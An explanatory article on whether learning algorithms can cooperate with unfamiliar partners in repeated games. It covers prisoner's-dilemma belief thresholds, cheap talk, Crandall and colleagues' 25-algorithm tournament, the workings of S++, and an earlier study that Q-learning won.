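# Can general-purpose learning algorithms cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and what does signalling change?

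## Repeated games, learning partners and costless messages

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the repeated version, the same two players meet round after round, so a player who exploits the other may face retaliation in later rounds. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have used the game for decades to study how self-interested players come to cooperate. Some of the players are now learning algorithms, which are programs that adjust what they do based on the results they get. This raises the question of whether a program built to learn in many different situations can reach mutual cooperation with an unfamiliar partner, meaning a person or machine whose strategy or learning rule the program doesn't know beforehand and hasn't trained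 with.

### One round and many

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* describes a version of the game with caps. Two people, Rose and Bill, own one cap each, and each likes the colour of the other's cap better. Having both caps is best for either of them, and having none is worst. Each must decide whether to hold on to their own cap or hand it over. Suppose each values having both caps at 5, only the other's cap at 3, only their own original cap at 1, and no cap at 0. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used these numbers to score his computer tournaments in the 1980s, according to the Axelrod documentation's *Background to Axelrod’s Tournament*. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) used them to compare learning algorithms in *Cooperating with machines*.

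| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is the player's payoff, and the second is the partner's. Defecting earns the player 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Both players therefore defect and earn 1 each, although they would earn 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

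The payoffs can be other numbers, as long as they stay in the same order. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, write T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5 in the table), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector (0), and require T > R > P > S. Researchers often also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round. With the payoffs in the table, taking turns would earn each player an average of 2.5 a round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

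In theory, playing a fixed number of rounds does not help players cooperate. Nothing follows the last round, so both players defect in it as they would in a single game. Both can foresee this, so cooperating in the round before earns no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Friedman and Oprea (2012) recount in *A Continuous Dilemma* that John Nash made this point in private correspondence. He also saw that patient players can sustain cooperation if the rounds never end.

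Laboratories cannot run endless games, so experimenters end them at random. After every round, the game continues with a fixed probability that all players know, called the continuation probability, δ. It acts as a discount factor because a round that may never happen counts for less today. A supergame is the complete game with one partner, from first round to last. At δ = 0.8, it lasts five rounds on average, and players cannot tell during a round whether it is the last.

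A strategy for such a game is a rule that picks a move after every possible history. Four simple strategies recur throughout the experiments. Always defect never cooperates. Grim trigger cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good. Tit-for-tat, which won both of Axelrod's tournaments, cooperates first and then copies the partner's previous move. Win-stay-lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise.

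The three cooperative rules behave alike until a player defects by accident. After that, two grim-trigger players never cooperate again. Two tit-for-tat players take turns retaliating until another slip breaks the pattern. Two win-stay-lose-shift players both defect in the next round and, because their moves matched, both cooperate in the round after that. But against a partner who always defects, win-stay-lose-shift returns to cooperation every second round and gets 0 each time it does.

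To see why repetition makes cooperation possible, suppose both players use grim trigger. A player who keeps cooperating earns 3 in every round, or 3/(1 − δ) in expectation. A player who defects at once earns 5 and then 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in expectation. Cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when δ is 1/2 or more. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, an experiment that pairs people with a language model, give the general condition as δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), which is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2 with the numbers in the table.

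Cooperation is an equilibrium above that value, but mutual defection is an equilibrium at every δ, because a player who cooperates with someone who will always defect only loses a point. The folk theorem shows that a wide range of outcomes in between can also be equilibria. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible but does not ensure it. The outcome two players reach depends on what each expects of the other, and strangers have little to base those expectations on.

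### How much trust cooperation needs

The problem becomes tractable when players choose between only two strategies, grim trigger and always defect. Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, used such a comparison to measure how risky cooperation is, and their measure is now a standard tool in experimental economics. With δ = 0.8 and the payoffs above, a supergame has five expected rounds. Two grim-trigger players each earn 3 per round, for a total of 15. A grim-trigger player who meets a player who always defects earns 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the four expected rounds that follow, for a total of 4. The defector earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other four, for a total of 9. Two players who always defect earn 5 each over the supergame.

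| Expected total at δ = 0.8 | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays grim trigger** | 15 | 4 |
| **Player always defects** | 9 | 5 |

This is now a coordination game rather than a dilemma. The best reply to grim trigger is grim trigger (15 against 9), and the best reply to always defect is always defect (5 against 4). Game theorists call this type of coordination game a stag hunt. The good outcome requires both players to cooperate, while either player can secure the poorer one alone.

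Let p be the probability that the player assigns to meeting a conditional cooperator. Grim trigger then has an expected payoff of 15p + 4(1 − p), and always defect has 9p + 5(1 − p). These are equal when 6p = 1 − p, so p = 1/7. This is the belief threshold, the lowest probability of facing a conditional cooperator at which starting to cooperate does as well as always defecting. A player who thinks that one stranger in five is a conditional cooperator should therefore start by cooperating, even though the other four will take advantage of it.

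With δ = 0.6, the expected length falls to 2.5 rounds, and the four totals become 7.5, 1.5, 6.5 and 2.5. Setting 7.5p + 1.5(1 − p) = 6.5p + 2.5(1 − p) gives p = 1 − p, so the threshold rises to 1/2.

The reason lies in the two possible mistakes. Trusting a defector costs one point at any δ, since the damage ends after the first round. Defecting on a conditional cooperator forfeits the whole stream of later cooperation, which is worth 6 points at δ = 0.8 and only 1 point at δ = 0.6. Vespa, Weidman and Wilson (2021), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, write the threshold for any prisoner's dilemma as

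p* = (1 − δ)s / [δ − (1 − δ)(g − s)]

where g is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator and s the loss from cooperating with a defector, both measured in units of R − P. The payoffs 0, 1, 3 and 5 give g = 1 and s = 1/2, and the formula simplifies to (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1). At δ = 0.5 it equals 1: cooperation is an equilibrium there, but only for a player who is certain of the partner. At δ = 0.9 it is 1/17.

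Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, note that tit-for-tat can replace grim trigger in this comparison because it treats a constant defector the same way. Win-stay-lose-shift cannot replace it, because always defecting against win-stay-lose-shift earns 5 and 1 alternately, which is worth about 16.1 at δ = 0.8, more than the 15 from cooperating. "Conditional cooperator" must therefore mean a player who stops cooperating with a defector and does not resume.

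This simple model partly predicts how people play, but a low threshold does not guarantee cooperation. Vespa and colleagues reanalysed data on 996 participants in 18 versions of the game. First-round cooperation was low wherever the threshold exceeded 1/2, and below 1/2 it rose as the threshold fell. Below 1/2, cooperation is risk dominant, meaning that it is the better bet for a player who thinks each kind of partner is equally likely. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's own experiment, 266 students played between 23 and 77 supergames each, with a new random partner each time. Cooperation dwindled with experience where it was not an equilibrium. Where it was an equilibrium, it sometimes stayed low, and in several sessions it declined even though it was risk dominant.

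### What a promise can do

If players' choices depend on their beliefs about their partners, a message before the first round might change what they do. Economists call messages cheap talk when they are free to send and not binding. Take the game with δ = 0.6 and a player who believes that 40 per cent of strangers cooperate conditionally. Cooperation requires a belief of at least half, so the player defects. Suppose the partner now sends the message "I will cooperate as long as you do." If all conditional cooperators send it and only half of the constant defectors do, then 40 of every 70 senders, or 57 per cent, are conditional cooperators. This is above the threshold, so the player's best move is now to cooperate, although no payoff has changed. At δ = 0.8 the same player would have cooperated without a message.

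The message in this example is informative only because some defectors don't send it. If they all did, only 40 in 100 senders would mean it and the player would learn nothing. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) set out two tests for whether a listener should believe a stated intention. A message is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, has reason to carry it out. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants to be believed only when it is true.

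In their simplest case, two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, want to eat together and have three equally good restaurants to choose from. Susan's message "I'm off to Eatery 2" passes both tests, since she gains nothing by sending Roberto to the wrong place. Teamwork is similar, because the players share a goal and need only match their plans, and much work on machines as teammates deals with that problem. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game, in which interests partly agree and partly clash, so a partner may gain by lying.

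In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails both tests. The speaker wants the listener to cooperate whether or not the promise is sincere, and has no reason to keep it afterwards. The listener does better by defecting whatever they believe the speaker will do, so the promise gives them no reason to cooperate.

In a repeated game, a promise to play grim trigger is self-committing when δ is high enough. At δ = 0.8, a speaker who expects the partner to play grim trigger earns 15 by doing the same and 9 by defecting. The promise is still not self-signalling, because a constant defector earns 9 if the partner trusts it and 5 if not, and so will make the same promise.

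Robert Aumann raised this objection in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). His example is a stag hunt in which two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, he gets 0 and the other gets 8. Each hunter therefore wants the other to hunt stag, whatever he plans to do himself. Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, 2000).

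Farrell and Rabin accept that the argument has force but doubt its conclusion, and suspect that talk would still do a good deal to get the hunters to choose the stag. They then apply the argument to two firms that might play grim trigger in a market, each restricting output for as long as the other does. An invitation to collude fails the self-signalling test there for Aumann's reason, yet antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices, and experiments mostly support the law's premise that such talk helps firms collude. Farrell and Rabin add that the invitation would be self-signalling if the punishment for cheating were sufficiently worse than never having cooperated. The game with payoffs 0, 1, 3 and 5 does not meet this condition, because grim trigger punishes cheating with ordinary mutual defection.

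This relies more on an assumption about how people behave than on a logical refutation. A better argument for it concerns timing. Charness cites an earlier remark by Farrell that Aumann's criticism is compelling if a player chooses a move before a message, but much less clear if the message comes first. A speaker who has not yet chosen a move, and who expects to be believed, does best to mean what he says.

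Charness tested both positions on students in Barcelona, with a new random partner in each of ten periods and a written note from one player to the other. One of his games used Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten and has a belief threshold of 7/8, far higher than in the repeated dilemmas above. Both players took the stag option in 17 per cent of cases without notes and in 77 of 90 cases (86 per cent) with them. Senders who had announced the stag option chose it 79 times in 89 (89 per cent), just above the threshold needed to justify the receivers' trust. When Charness made senders fix their choice before writing, the results moved towards Aumann's prediction. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, 79 per cent of notes promised cooperation, and senders kept 12 per cent of those promises.

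Charness also reports a less favourable result from Clark and colleagues, whose experiment used payoffs of Aumann's type and let both players send messages. Players announced the efficient choice 81 per cent of the time but made it 42 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent when they could not communicate. Most pairs still missed the efficient outcome when they could send messages.

Costless messages can greatly increase cooperation in repeated dilemmas. Vespa and colleagues let participants chat freely before play in a setting where cooperation after the first round had stayed below one per cent. With chat, cooperation reached 95 per cent in the first round and 80 per cent in later rounds. The effect vanished when they lowered the continuation probability until cooperation was only just an equilibrium. This puts the threshold at 1, meaning that a player should cooperate only if certain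 that the partner will too. A stranger's promise rarely creates that certainty, so the result is what one would expect if chat works by changing beliefs.

These results are about people, who share a language and, as Farrell and Rabin remark, seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. A program need not share this tendency, and its messages may have no connection with its next move. Whether the effect carries over to machines therefore has to be tested, and much of the evidence comes from trials of the talking algorithm S#, in which messages raised cooperation with people.

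### Learning from a stranger, and before meeting one

The threshold calculation covers two kinds of partner, but real strangers are more varied, and the best reply depends on the partner. At δ = 0.8, always defecting is best against a constant defector, and steady cooperation is best against grim trigger. Against a partner who cooperates unconditionally, a player earns 25 points by always defecting and 15 by cooperating. Finding out which kind of partner one has met can lose many points. A player who defects once as a test against tit-for-tat can accept one round of retaliation and return to cooperation, for a total of 14.6 instead of 15. Against grim trigger, the same test leaves the player with at most 9.

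Crandall and colleagues say that an algorithm needs generality, flexibility and learning speed to do well with unfamiliar partners. Generality means performing well across many games. A rule made for the prisoner's dilemma may fail in other games. For example, if the temptation payoff were 8 instead of 5, two players who took turns defecting would each average 4 a round, more than the 3 from steady cooperation. Grim trigger would prevent this because it defects forever after the other player's first defection.

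An algorithm is flexible if it forms good relationships without knowing in advance how its partners behave. It has to discourage partners who want to exploit it and draw cooperation out of those who are merely suspicious. The partner may also be learning, which undermines the simplest way to learn, comparing moves as if the partner's behaviour were fixed. If a partner has cooperated in a fraction q of past rounds and q stayed fixed, cooperating would earn 3q per round and defecting would earn 5q + (1 − q), or 4q + 1, which is always more. A learner that makes this comparison will therefore choose to defect. Cooperation is worthwhile only because of how the partner reacts to it, which the comparison leaves out. This is one reason many otherwise capable learners fail to cooperate.

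Algorithms that play with people must learn quickly, because people will not wait through a long learning period. Crandall and colleagues observe that many machine-learning algorithms need thousands of rounds to form a cooperative relationship, if they ever do. A supergame with δ = 0.8 has about a one in 70,000 chance of lasting more than 50 rounds.

One way to deal with the shortage of rounds is to learn before the game starts. Some algorithms begin each encounter with no experience and learn only during play. Basic Q-learning, for example, estimates the long-run payoff of each action in each situation and updates the estimate after every round. Other systems do most of their learning beforehand, against a range of training partners or from large bodies of text, and enter the game with fixed weights, the numbers inside a neural network that training sets. They can still respond to a partner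 through in-context adaptation, which means adjusting to the history of the current game. The language model in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment is of this second type. The experimenters used one fixed version and reset it before each supergame, so it kept no memory of earlier games. Within a game, it could use the record of moves and, in treatments that allowed chat, the conversation.

People combine the two: they arrive with norms and intuitions about cooperation, and in the laboratory they also learn from one supergame to the next what strangers in that room tend to do. This learning has a strong effect. Dal Bó and Fréchette, who pooled data from 15 papers in their survey, estimate that raising the continuation probability from 0.105 to 0.895 adds about 13 percentage points to first-round cooperation in a person's first supergame and about 61 in the fifteenth. The partner is new each time,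 so the player's expectations of partners in general have improved.

In terms of the threshold, earlier experience sets a player's initial belief, and learning during play revises it. A program that starts blank can only learn during play, so comparing it with an experienced student partly compares what each had learned before they met. Training the program beforehand creates a different problem, because a partner who resembles its training partners is no longer unfamiliar. The extreme case is self-play, where copies of the same algorithm play each other. They share every convention before the first round, so their success together is weak evidence of how either would do with a stranger.

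## A tournament of 25 algorithms for repeated games

Before they built a program to play with people, Crandall and colleagues ran a computer tournament of 25 existing algorithms. Each algorithm played repeated games against every entrant, including a copy of itself, with no advance information about its partner. They wanted to find out whether any of the algorithms could form profitable relationships with many kinds of partner in many kinds of game.

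The entrants came from economics, evolutionary biology and computer science. Some follow a fixed rule, such as win-stay-lose-shift. Another fixed rule extends generous tit-for-tat to any two-player game by offering the partner a bargain and punishing any breach. Bully plays for an outcome that favours itself and leaves the partner to adjust. Other entrants are learning algorithms, such as basic Q-learning. Fictitious play counts how often the partner has made each move and chooses the best reply to those frequencies. Exp3 and GIGA-WoLF keep regret low. Regret is how much more a player would have earned by always playing the best single action against the same moves from the partner. Several entrants are expert algorithms, which learn which of a set of ready strategies, called experts, to follow. A program that moves at random provided a baseline. The table of results lists no deep reinforcement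 learners, which are programs that learn from rewards using many-layered neural networks.

Each game has two players with two moves each, which makes four possible outcomes. A player can rank four outcomes from worst to best in 24 ways, so two players give 24 × 24 = 576 combinations. Swapping the names of a player's two moves does not change the game, so that count includes each game four times, and there are only 144 different structures. The prisoner's dilemma is one of them. In 36 of the others, both players have the same favourite outcome, so there is little conflict between them.

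The researchers ranked the algorithms separately for games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. Even the shortest games are long compared with those in experiments with people. For a supergame to last 100 rounds on average, the probability of continuing after each round must be 0.99.

### Six measures of success

The simplest measure is the round-robin average, an algorithm's mean payoff over all games and partners. The best score is the percentage of partners against which the algorithm earned more than any other entrant did, so it shows how often someone who knew the partner's algorithm would have chosen this one. The worst-case score is the algorithm's lowest relative score, which shows how well the algorithm limits its losses.

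An algorithm's average score depends strongly on which others take part. Suppose, for example, that tit-for-tat, always defect and always cooperate play each other and themselves in prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds, with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5.

| Points over 100 rounds | Against tit-for-tat | Against always defect | Against always cooperate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 300 | 99 | 300 | 233.0 |
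| **Always defect** | 104 | 100 | 500 | 234.7 |
| **Always cooperate** | 300 | 0 | 300 | 200.0 |

Always defect wins narrowly. Without the unconditional cooperator, it would average 102 and tit-for-tat 199.5. One gullible entrant is enough to reverse the order.

Crandall and colleagues therefore added three measures in which the mix of partners changes. One is the replicator dynamic, a model from evolutionary biology in which algorithms that earn more than the average become more common in the next generation. If the algorithms in the example start with equal shares, and each share is multiplied by the algorithm's payoff relative to the average, the unconditional cooperators shrink from 33 to 30 per cent of the population after one generation. Tit-for-tat then leads always defect by 229 points to 221, because always defect relied on exploiting the unconditional cooperators, which are now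 less common. In the study, the dynamic ran for 10,000 generations, and the measure was each algorithm's share of the population. The other two measures come from two kinds of elimination tournament, in which weaker algorithms drop out and the survivors have to do well against each other.

Six measures at three lengths give 18 rankings. The table shows seven of the 25 entrants, with 1 as the best rank.

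| Algorithm | Average payoff, 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 50,000 rounds | Mean of all 18 ranks | Best and worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 and 2 |
| Bully | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.8 | 1 and 20 |
| Q-learning | 17 | 17 | 7 | 14.4 | 4 and 20 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 11 | 14 | 22 | 15.3 | 8 and 23 |
| Exp3 | 19 | 23 | 11 | 17.2 | 6 and 25 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 9 | 17 | 24 | 17.6 | 9 and 25 |
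| GIGA-WoLF | 14 | 19 | 23 | 18.1 | 13 and 23 |

S++, an expert algorithm, came first in 15 of the 18 rankings and second in the other three, behind fictitious play once and Bully twice. No other entrant was nearly as consistent. Bully shared first place for average payoff in the longest games but was 20th on the worst-case score at the same length. It earns a lot from partners who give way but can do badly with others.

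### Why capable learners did badly

Exp3 and GIGA-WoLF ranked low, even though they minimise regret, a method central to the programs that became champions at poker. Regret compares a player's score with what another strategy would have earned if the partner's moves had stayed the same. If a player and tit-for-tat both cooperate for 100 rounds, the player earns 300 points. Constant defection would have earned 500 against those same 100 moves, so the player's regret is 200. In an actual game, though, tit-for-tat would have responded to constant defection by defecting from the second round on, and the player would have earned 5 + 99 = 104.

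A player who actually defects throughout earns the 104 points. Its partner cooperates once and defects 99 times, and defecting is the better move against that sequence in every round, so the player's regret is zero. By this measure, the player with 104 points has done better than the player with 300. *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (Crandall, 2014), which introduced S++, uses the same pairing to show that lower regret can mean lower payoffs.

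In the prisoner's dilemma, this problem arises with every partner. Compared with constant defection, each round of cooperation adds 2 points of regret if the partner cooperated and 1 point if the partner defected. A player who cooperates in a fraction c of the rounds therefore has an average regret of at least c. GIGA-WoLF is mathematically guaranteed to have an average regret that does not stay above zero in the long run. If regret is measured against always cooperating and always defecting, that guarantee can hold only if GIGA-WoLF's rate of cooperation falls toward zero.

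Regret is a sound guide in poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss and there is no cooperation to forgo, and in games where the partner's moves do not depend on the player's own. To check how often it misleads, Crandall ran several learning algorithms against four partners in a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma. Against three of them, the algorithms with lower regret tended to earn more. Against the fourth, an expert algorithm called S, the algorithms with higher regret earned substantially more. Relying on regret does the most harm with partners who will cooperate if the other side does, and these are the partners who matter most here.

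Crandall proposed a different measure, disappointment, which compares a player's earnings with what the best available strategy would have earned, given how the partner would have reacted to it. In the tit-for-tat example, the constant defector has a disappointment of 300 − 104 = 196, and the cooperator has none. Unlike regret, disappointment always ranks algorithms by what they earn against a given partner. But it is useful only for judging algorithms after the game, because a player cannot see how the partner would have reacted to moves that were never made.

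The regret argument fits GIGA-WoLF best, since its rank on average payoff falls from 14th to 23rd as games get longer. Exp3, by contrast, was not confined to two fixed moves in comparisons that gave it the same elaborate strategies as S++. Its rank improves from 23rd at 1,000 rounds to 11th at 50,000, so much of its problem is slow learning.

Exp3 and similar algorithms learn which strategy is good by trying them all. For the prisoner's dilemma, Crandall gave his expert algorithms twelve strategies to choose from. Trying each of them for ten rounds takes 120 rounds, which is longer than the tournament's shortest games. A player who cycles through a dozen strategies also seems incoherent to its partner, and a partner who is also trying to learn finds no stable pattern to cooperate with. The trials themselves can therefore cause poor results during the trial phase.

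Other learners also ranked higher in longer games. Q-learning rose from 17th to 7th in average payoff, and M-Qubed, another reinforcement learner, rose from 20th at 1,000 rounds to 4th at 50,000. S++ was the only machine-learning algorithm that quickly reached mutual cooperation with a copy of itself in prisoner's dilemmas and did comparably well across the other two-by-two games.

Win-stay-lose-shift and generous tit-for-tat are fixed strategies with no learning period, but they fell towards the bottom of the rankings as the games got longer. Both do well in prisoner's dilemmas, but they did badly over the full set of 144 games because the right response to a stubborn partner differs from game to game.

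The game of Chicken shows why. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. In Crandall's version, each driver gets 0.84 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.33 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get 0. If the partner always drives on, the best reply is to swerve every time, which earns 0.33 a round. Tit-for-tat swerves once and then copies the partner, so it gets 0 in every later round. Win-stay-lose-shift swerves every second round and averages about 0.17.

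In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a defector punishes the partner and is also the player's best move, since it earns 1 instead of 0. In Chicken, the same punishment lowers the player's payoff by 0.33 a round and achieves nothing if the partner never changes. A rule that cannot learn this keeps losing 0.33 a round for the whole game, which may last 50,000 rounds.

### How S++ works

S++ needs a description of the game before play starts, including both players' payoffs. From this it computes a range of possible bargains. It gives its own payoff a weight ω between 0 and 1 and its partner's payoff the weight 1 − ω, then finds the pair of moves with the highest weighted total. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 0, 1, 3 and 5, equal weights select mutual cooperation, worth 3 to each player. With ω = 0.9, the selected moves are defection by S++ and cooperation by the partner, which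 give S++ 5 and the partner 0. With ω = 0.1, the roles are reversed. Alternating between two of these outcomes gives three more bargains, with average payoffs (S++ first) of 4 and 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5, and 1.5 and 4.

S++ selects five bargains that differ in fairness and builds two experts from each. One is a trigger strategy, which plays its part of the bargain and punishes the partner for breaking it. The other is a follower, which plays its part and never punishes. Three more experts bring the total to 13: a simple reinforcement learner, a strategy that Crandall and colleagues label preventative, and the maximin strategy, which secures the highest payoff a player can guarantee whatever the partner does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the maximin strategy is to defect, which guarantees a payoff of 1.

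S++'s trigger strategies punish a defection only until the partner's total since then is lower than it would have been under the bargain, whereas grim trigger defects for the rest of the game. Suppose the bargain is mutual cooperation and the partner defects once, earning 5 instead of 3. S++ then defects, which holds the partner to at most 1 point a round. If the partner earns that 1 point each round, it has 6 points after one round of punishment, the same as it would have from two rounds of cooperation. After two rounds of punishment it has 7 instead of 9, and S++ offers to cooperate again.

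Each expert then receives a potential, ρ, which is the average payoff it could reach in favourable conditions. In Crandall's method, a trigger strategy's potential is what it earns if the partner makes the best reply, which normally means accepting the bargain. A follower's potential is the bargain's payoff if the partner already appears to be playing its part, and zero otherwise. The maximin strategy's potential is the payoff it guarantees.

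S++ compares these potentials with its aspiration level, α, the average payoff it currently treats as achievable. Only experts that could reach this level remain available. If E is the full set of experts and ρⱼ the potential of expert eⱼ, the set still available in round t is

E(t) = {eⱼ ∈ E : ρⱼ(t) ≥ α(t)}

This is the pruning rule. S++ picks one expert from the remaining set by a satisficing rule, which broadly means keeping an expert whose results are good enough and looking for another when they are not. It follows the chosen expert for m rounds and records the average payoff, R. Then it moves its aspiration level part of the way towards that payoff:

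α ← λ^m α + (1 − λ^m)R

The learning rate λ lies between 0 and 1. A value near 1 makes the aspiration level change slowly. After the update, S++ recalculates the potentials, prunes again and continues.

The aspiration level starts at the highest potential of any expert, so S++ initially aims for a high payoff. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma it starts at 4, the payoff from the lopsided bargain in which the partner always cooperates and S++ defects every second round. The partner refuses, both sides defect, and S++ averages 1 point a round. With λ^m = 0.9, the first update lowers the aspiration level to 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7, and the next three lower it to 3.43, 3.19 and 2.97. The experts that offer mutual cooperation have a potential of 3, so the pruning rule excludes them until the fourth update takes the aspiration level below 3.

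If the partner accepts mutual cooperation, R is 3 and the aspiration level rises towards 3 without passing it. The cooperative expert keeps meeting that level, so S++ has no reason to switch, and cooperation tends to last. If the partner keeps defecting, the aspiration level keeps falling and drops below 2.5 after three more updates. S++ can then try the bargain in which the two players take turns exploiting each other.

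The example also shows how long this method takes. Crandall used λ = 0.99, so λ^m is about 0.9 when m is ten rounds. The aspiration level needs 41 rounds of mutual defection to fall from 4 to below 3. This is fast compared with Q-learning but slow for supergames between people, which last five rounds on average when δ is 0.8.

Two further rules can override the pruning. If total earnings fall too far below what the maximin strategy would have guaranteed, S++ switches to that strategy, so no partner can exploit it indefinitely. If playing the best reply to the partner's past behaviour has earned at least as much as every other available expert, S++ sticks with the best reply. Crandall found that these overrides made a substantial difference in only a few cases, mostly against partners who never change.

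Most of the improvement comes from the pruning rule. Crandall added the whole package, including this rule, to four expert algorithms, among them Exp3 and S, and compared them with the originals against twelve partners in ten games. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, all four improved versions had an average disappointment below 0.05 after 1,000 rounds, substantially less than the originals. Because the same addition helped four different algorithms, the gain is unlikely to come from something peculiar to S++. In the later tournament, S, which lacks the pruning rule, had a mean rank of 6.4, compared with 1.2 for S++.

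The addition's design creates a weakness. Against Bully, the original version of one of the four algorithms did better than the improved version over the first 100 rounds. The best reply to Bully is to accept a poor deal, which an algorithm that starts with high aspirations is slow to do.

### What the ranking depends on

An algorithm can rank high in the tournament without being good at mutual cooperation, because the measures reward payoffs. Crandall and colleagues examined how S++ played Chicken. When two copies of S++ met, both first tried to get the better outcome at the other's expense, then moved to fair, cooperative strategies when this failed. Against Bully, S++ learned to give way. Against a reinforcement learner called MBRL-2, it kept pressing for the better outcome until MBRL-2 accepted the worse one, so S++ earned more. That counts as success in the tournament, but someone looking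 for an algorithm that treats its partners well would score it differently.

The overall ranking also gives little information about how well an algorithm does in any single game. Generous tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift rank low overall although both succeed in the prisoner's dilemma, which is only one of the 144 game structures. Ranks don't show how large the differences between algorithms are, either. Crandall mentions an earlier comparison of 16 algorithms in which the average payoffs of the best and the worst differed by only 0.07.

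More fundamentally, the field of partners matters because no algorithm can do well against everyone, as Crandall shows by adapting an earlier proof. One partner might cooperate for 100 rounds, then continue forever if the player's first 100 moves matched a secret sequence, and otherwise defect for good. A player who happened to play that sequence could defect from then on and earn close to the maximum. But the player has only one attempt and cannot know which of the 2^100 possible sequences is right, even if that sequence is among its strategies. This partner is contrived, but it shows that an algorithm can be general only with respect to some range of partners.

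Crandall openly designed S++ to deal with the kinds of algorithm that researchers had published, because he thought a program would probably meet these. Some of its expert strategies are suited to leading partners that learn, and others to following partners such as Bully. Eight of the twelve partners in his 2014 experiments are also named among the 25 entrants in the 2018 tournament. So although S++ had no information about which partner it faced in a given game, its designer knew much of the field in advance, and the partners were less unfamiliar than strangers would be.

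Crandall designed the winning algorithm, S++, and was also the lead author of the 2018 study, so he helped to choose the rival algorithms, their settings and the measures. There is no evidence that these choices were unfair, and three game lengths, 144 games and six measures leave less room for favourable selection than the small comparisons that usually accompany a new algorithm. S++ did use more information than some of the others, since it computes its bargains from both players' payoffs, while basic Q-learning uses only its own.

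### An earlier comparison that Q-learning won

An independent study provides a useful check on the method, but not on S++ itself, because the paper was written in 2008, years before S++ existed. *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms* (Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown, 2014) describes a tournament of 11 algorithms. It used 600 games from 13 families, with two to ten moves per player and all payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. Every pairing played every game, for a total of 72,600 matches. Each match lasted 100,000 rounds, and only the last 10,000 counted.

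Q-learning had the highest average payoff, 0.714. RVσ(t), a more elaborate algorithm that gradually shifts its probabilities towards moves with higher payoffs, averaged 0.710, a difference too small to show which is better. Random play averaged 0.480. Q-learning was the best algorithm, or statistically tied with the best, in 10 of the 13 families of games. The researchers had expected algorithms designed for games to do better, because Q-learning was designed for a single learner in an unchanging environment and treats its partner as part of that environment.

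The result seems to contradict the 2018 table, where Q-learning is 17th for average payoff at both 100 and 1,000 rounds. Much of the difference comes from timing. The version that Zawadzki and colleagues used makes about 400 random exploratory moves in a match, and the chance of such a move drops below 5 per cent only after about 2,800 rounds. It would still be exploring at the end of a 1,000-round game. They started scoring after 90,000 rounds, when the exploration was over. At 50,000 rounds, the closest comparison in the later tournament, Q-learning is 7th for average payoff and 4th for best score. Both studies are consistent with Q-learning performing poorly at first and well eventually.

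The choice of algorithms explains more of the difference. The earlier study did not include tit-for-tat or any other algorithm that could punish a partner. This probably also explains why the studies seem to disagree about regret. Zawadzki and colleagues found that lower regret went with higher payoffs for all 11 algorithms. Q-learning had the lowest average regret, 0.008, although it has no theoretical guarantee, unlike GIGA-WoLF and RVσ(t). Regret is calculated as if a partner's moves would have stayed the same had the algorithm played differently. This assumption is closer to the truth when partners do not retaliate, which makes regret a better guide.

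The main exception, the Traveler's Dilemma, supports this reading. In this game two players each name a sum, both are paid on the basis of the lower one, and the player who named it receives a bonus at the other's expense. Each gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only equilibrium has both naming the lowest sum allowed, which is one of the worst outcomes for the pair. For 10 of the 11 algorithms, higher regret in this game went with higher payoffs. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to a cooperative partner destroys the cooperation. Such games were a small part of the collection, which included the prisoner's dilemma only as one of many two-by-two games.

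Zawadzki and colleagues also asked which algorithm someone should choose when the other side is choosing too. They treated the choice as a single-round game, with average payoffs from the tournament as the rewards, and recalculated the game on thousands of random subsamples of their data. In 90.2 per cent of the subsamples, Q-learning on both sides was an equilibrium. In the rest, the equilibrium paired Q-learning with an algorithm called determined, a relative of Bully that always plays its part of the equilibrium that gives it the highest payoff. But Q-learning was not the best reply to every opponent; for example, determined did best against RVσ(t).

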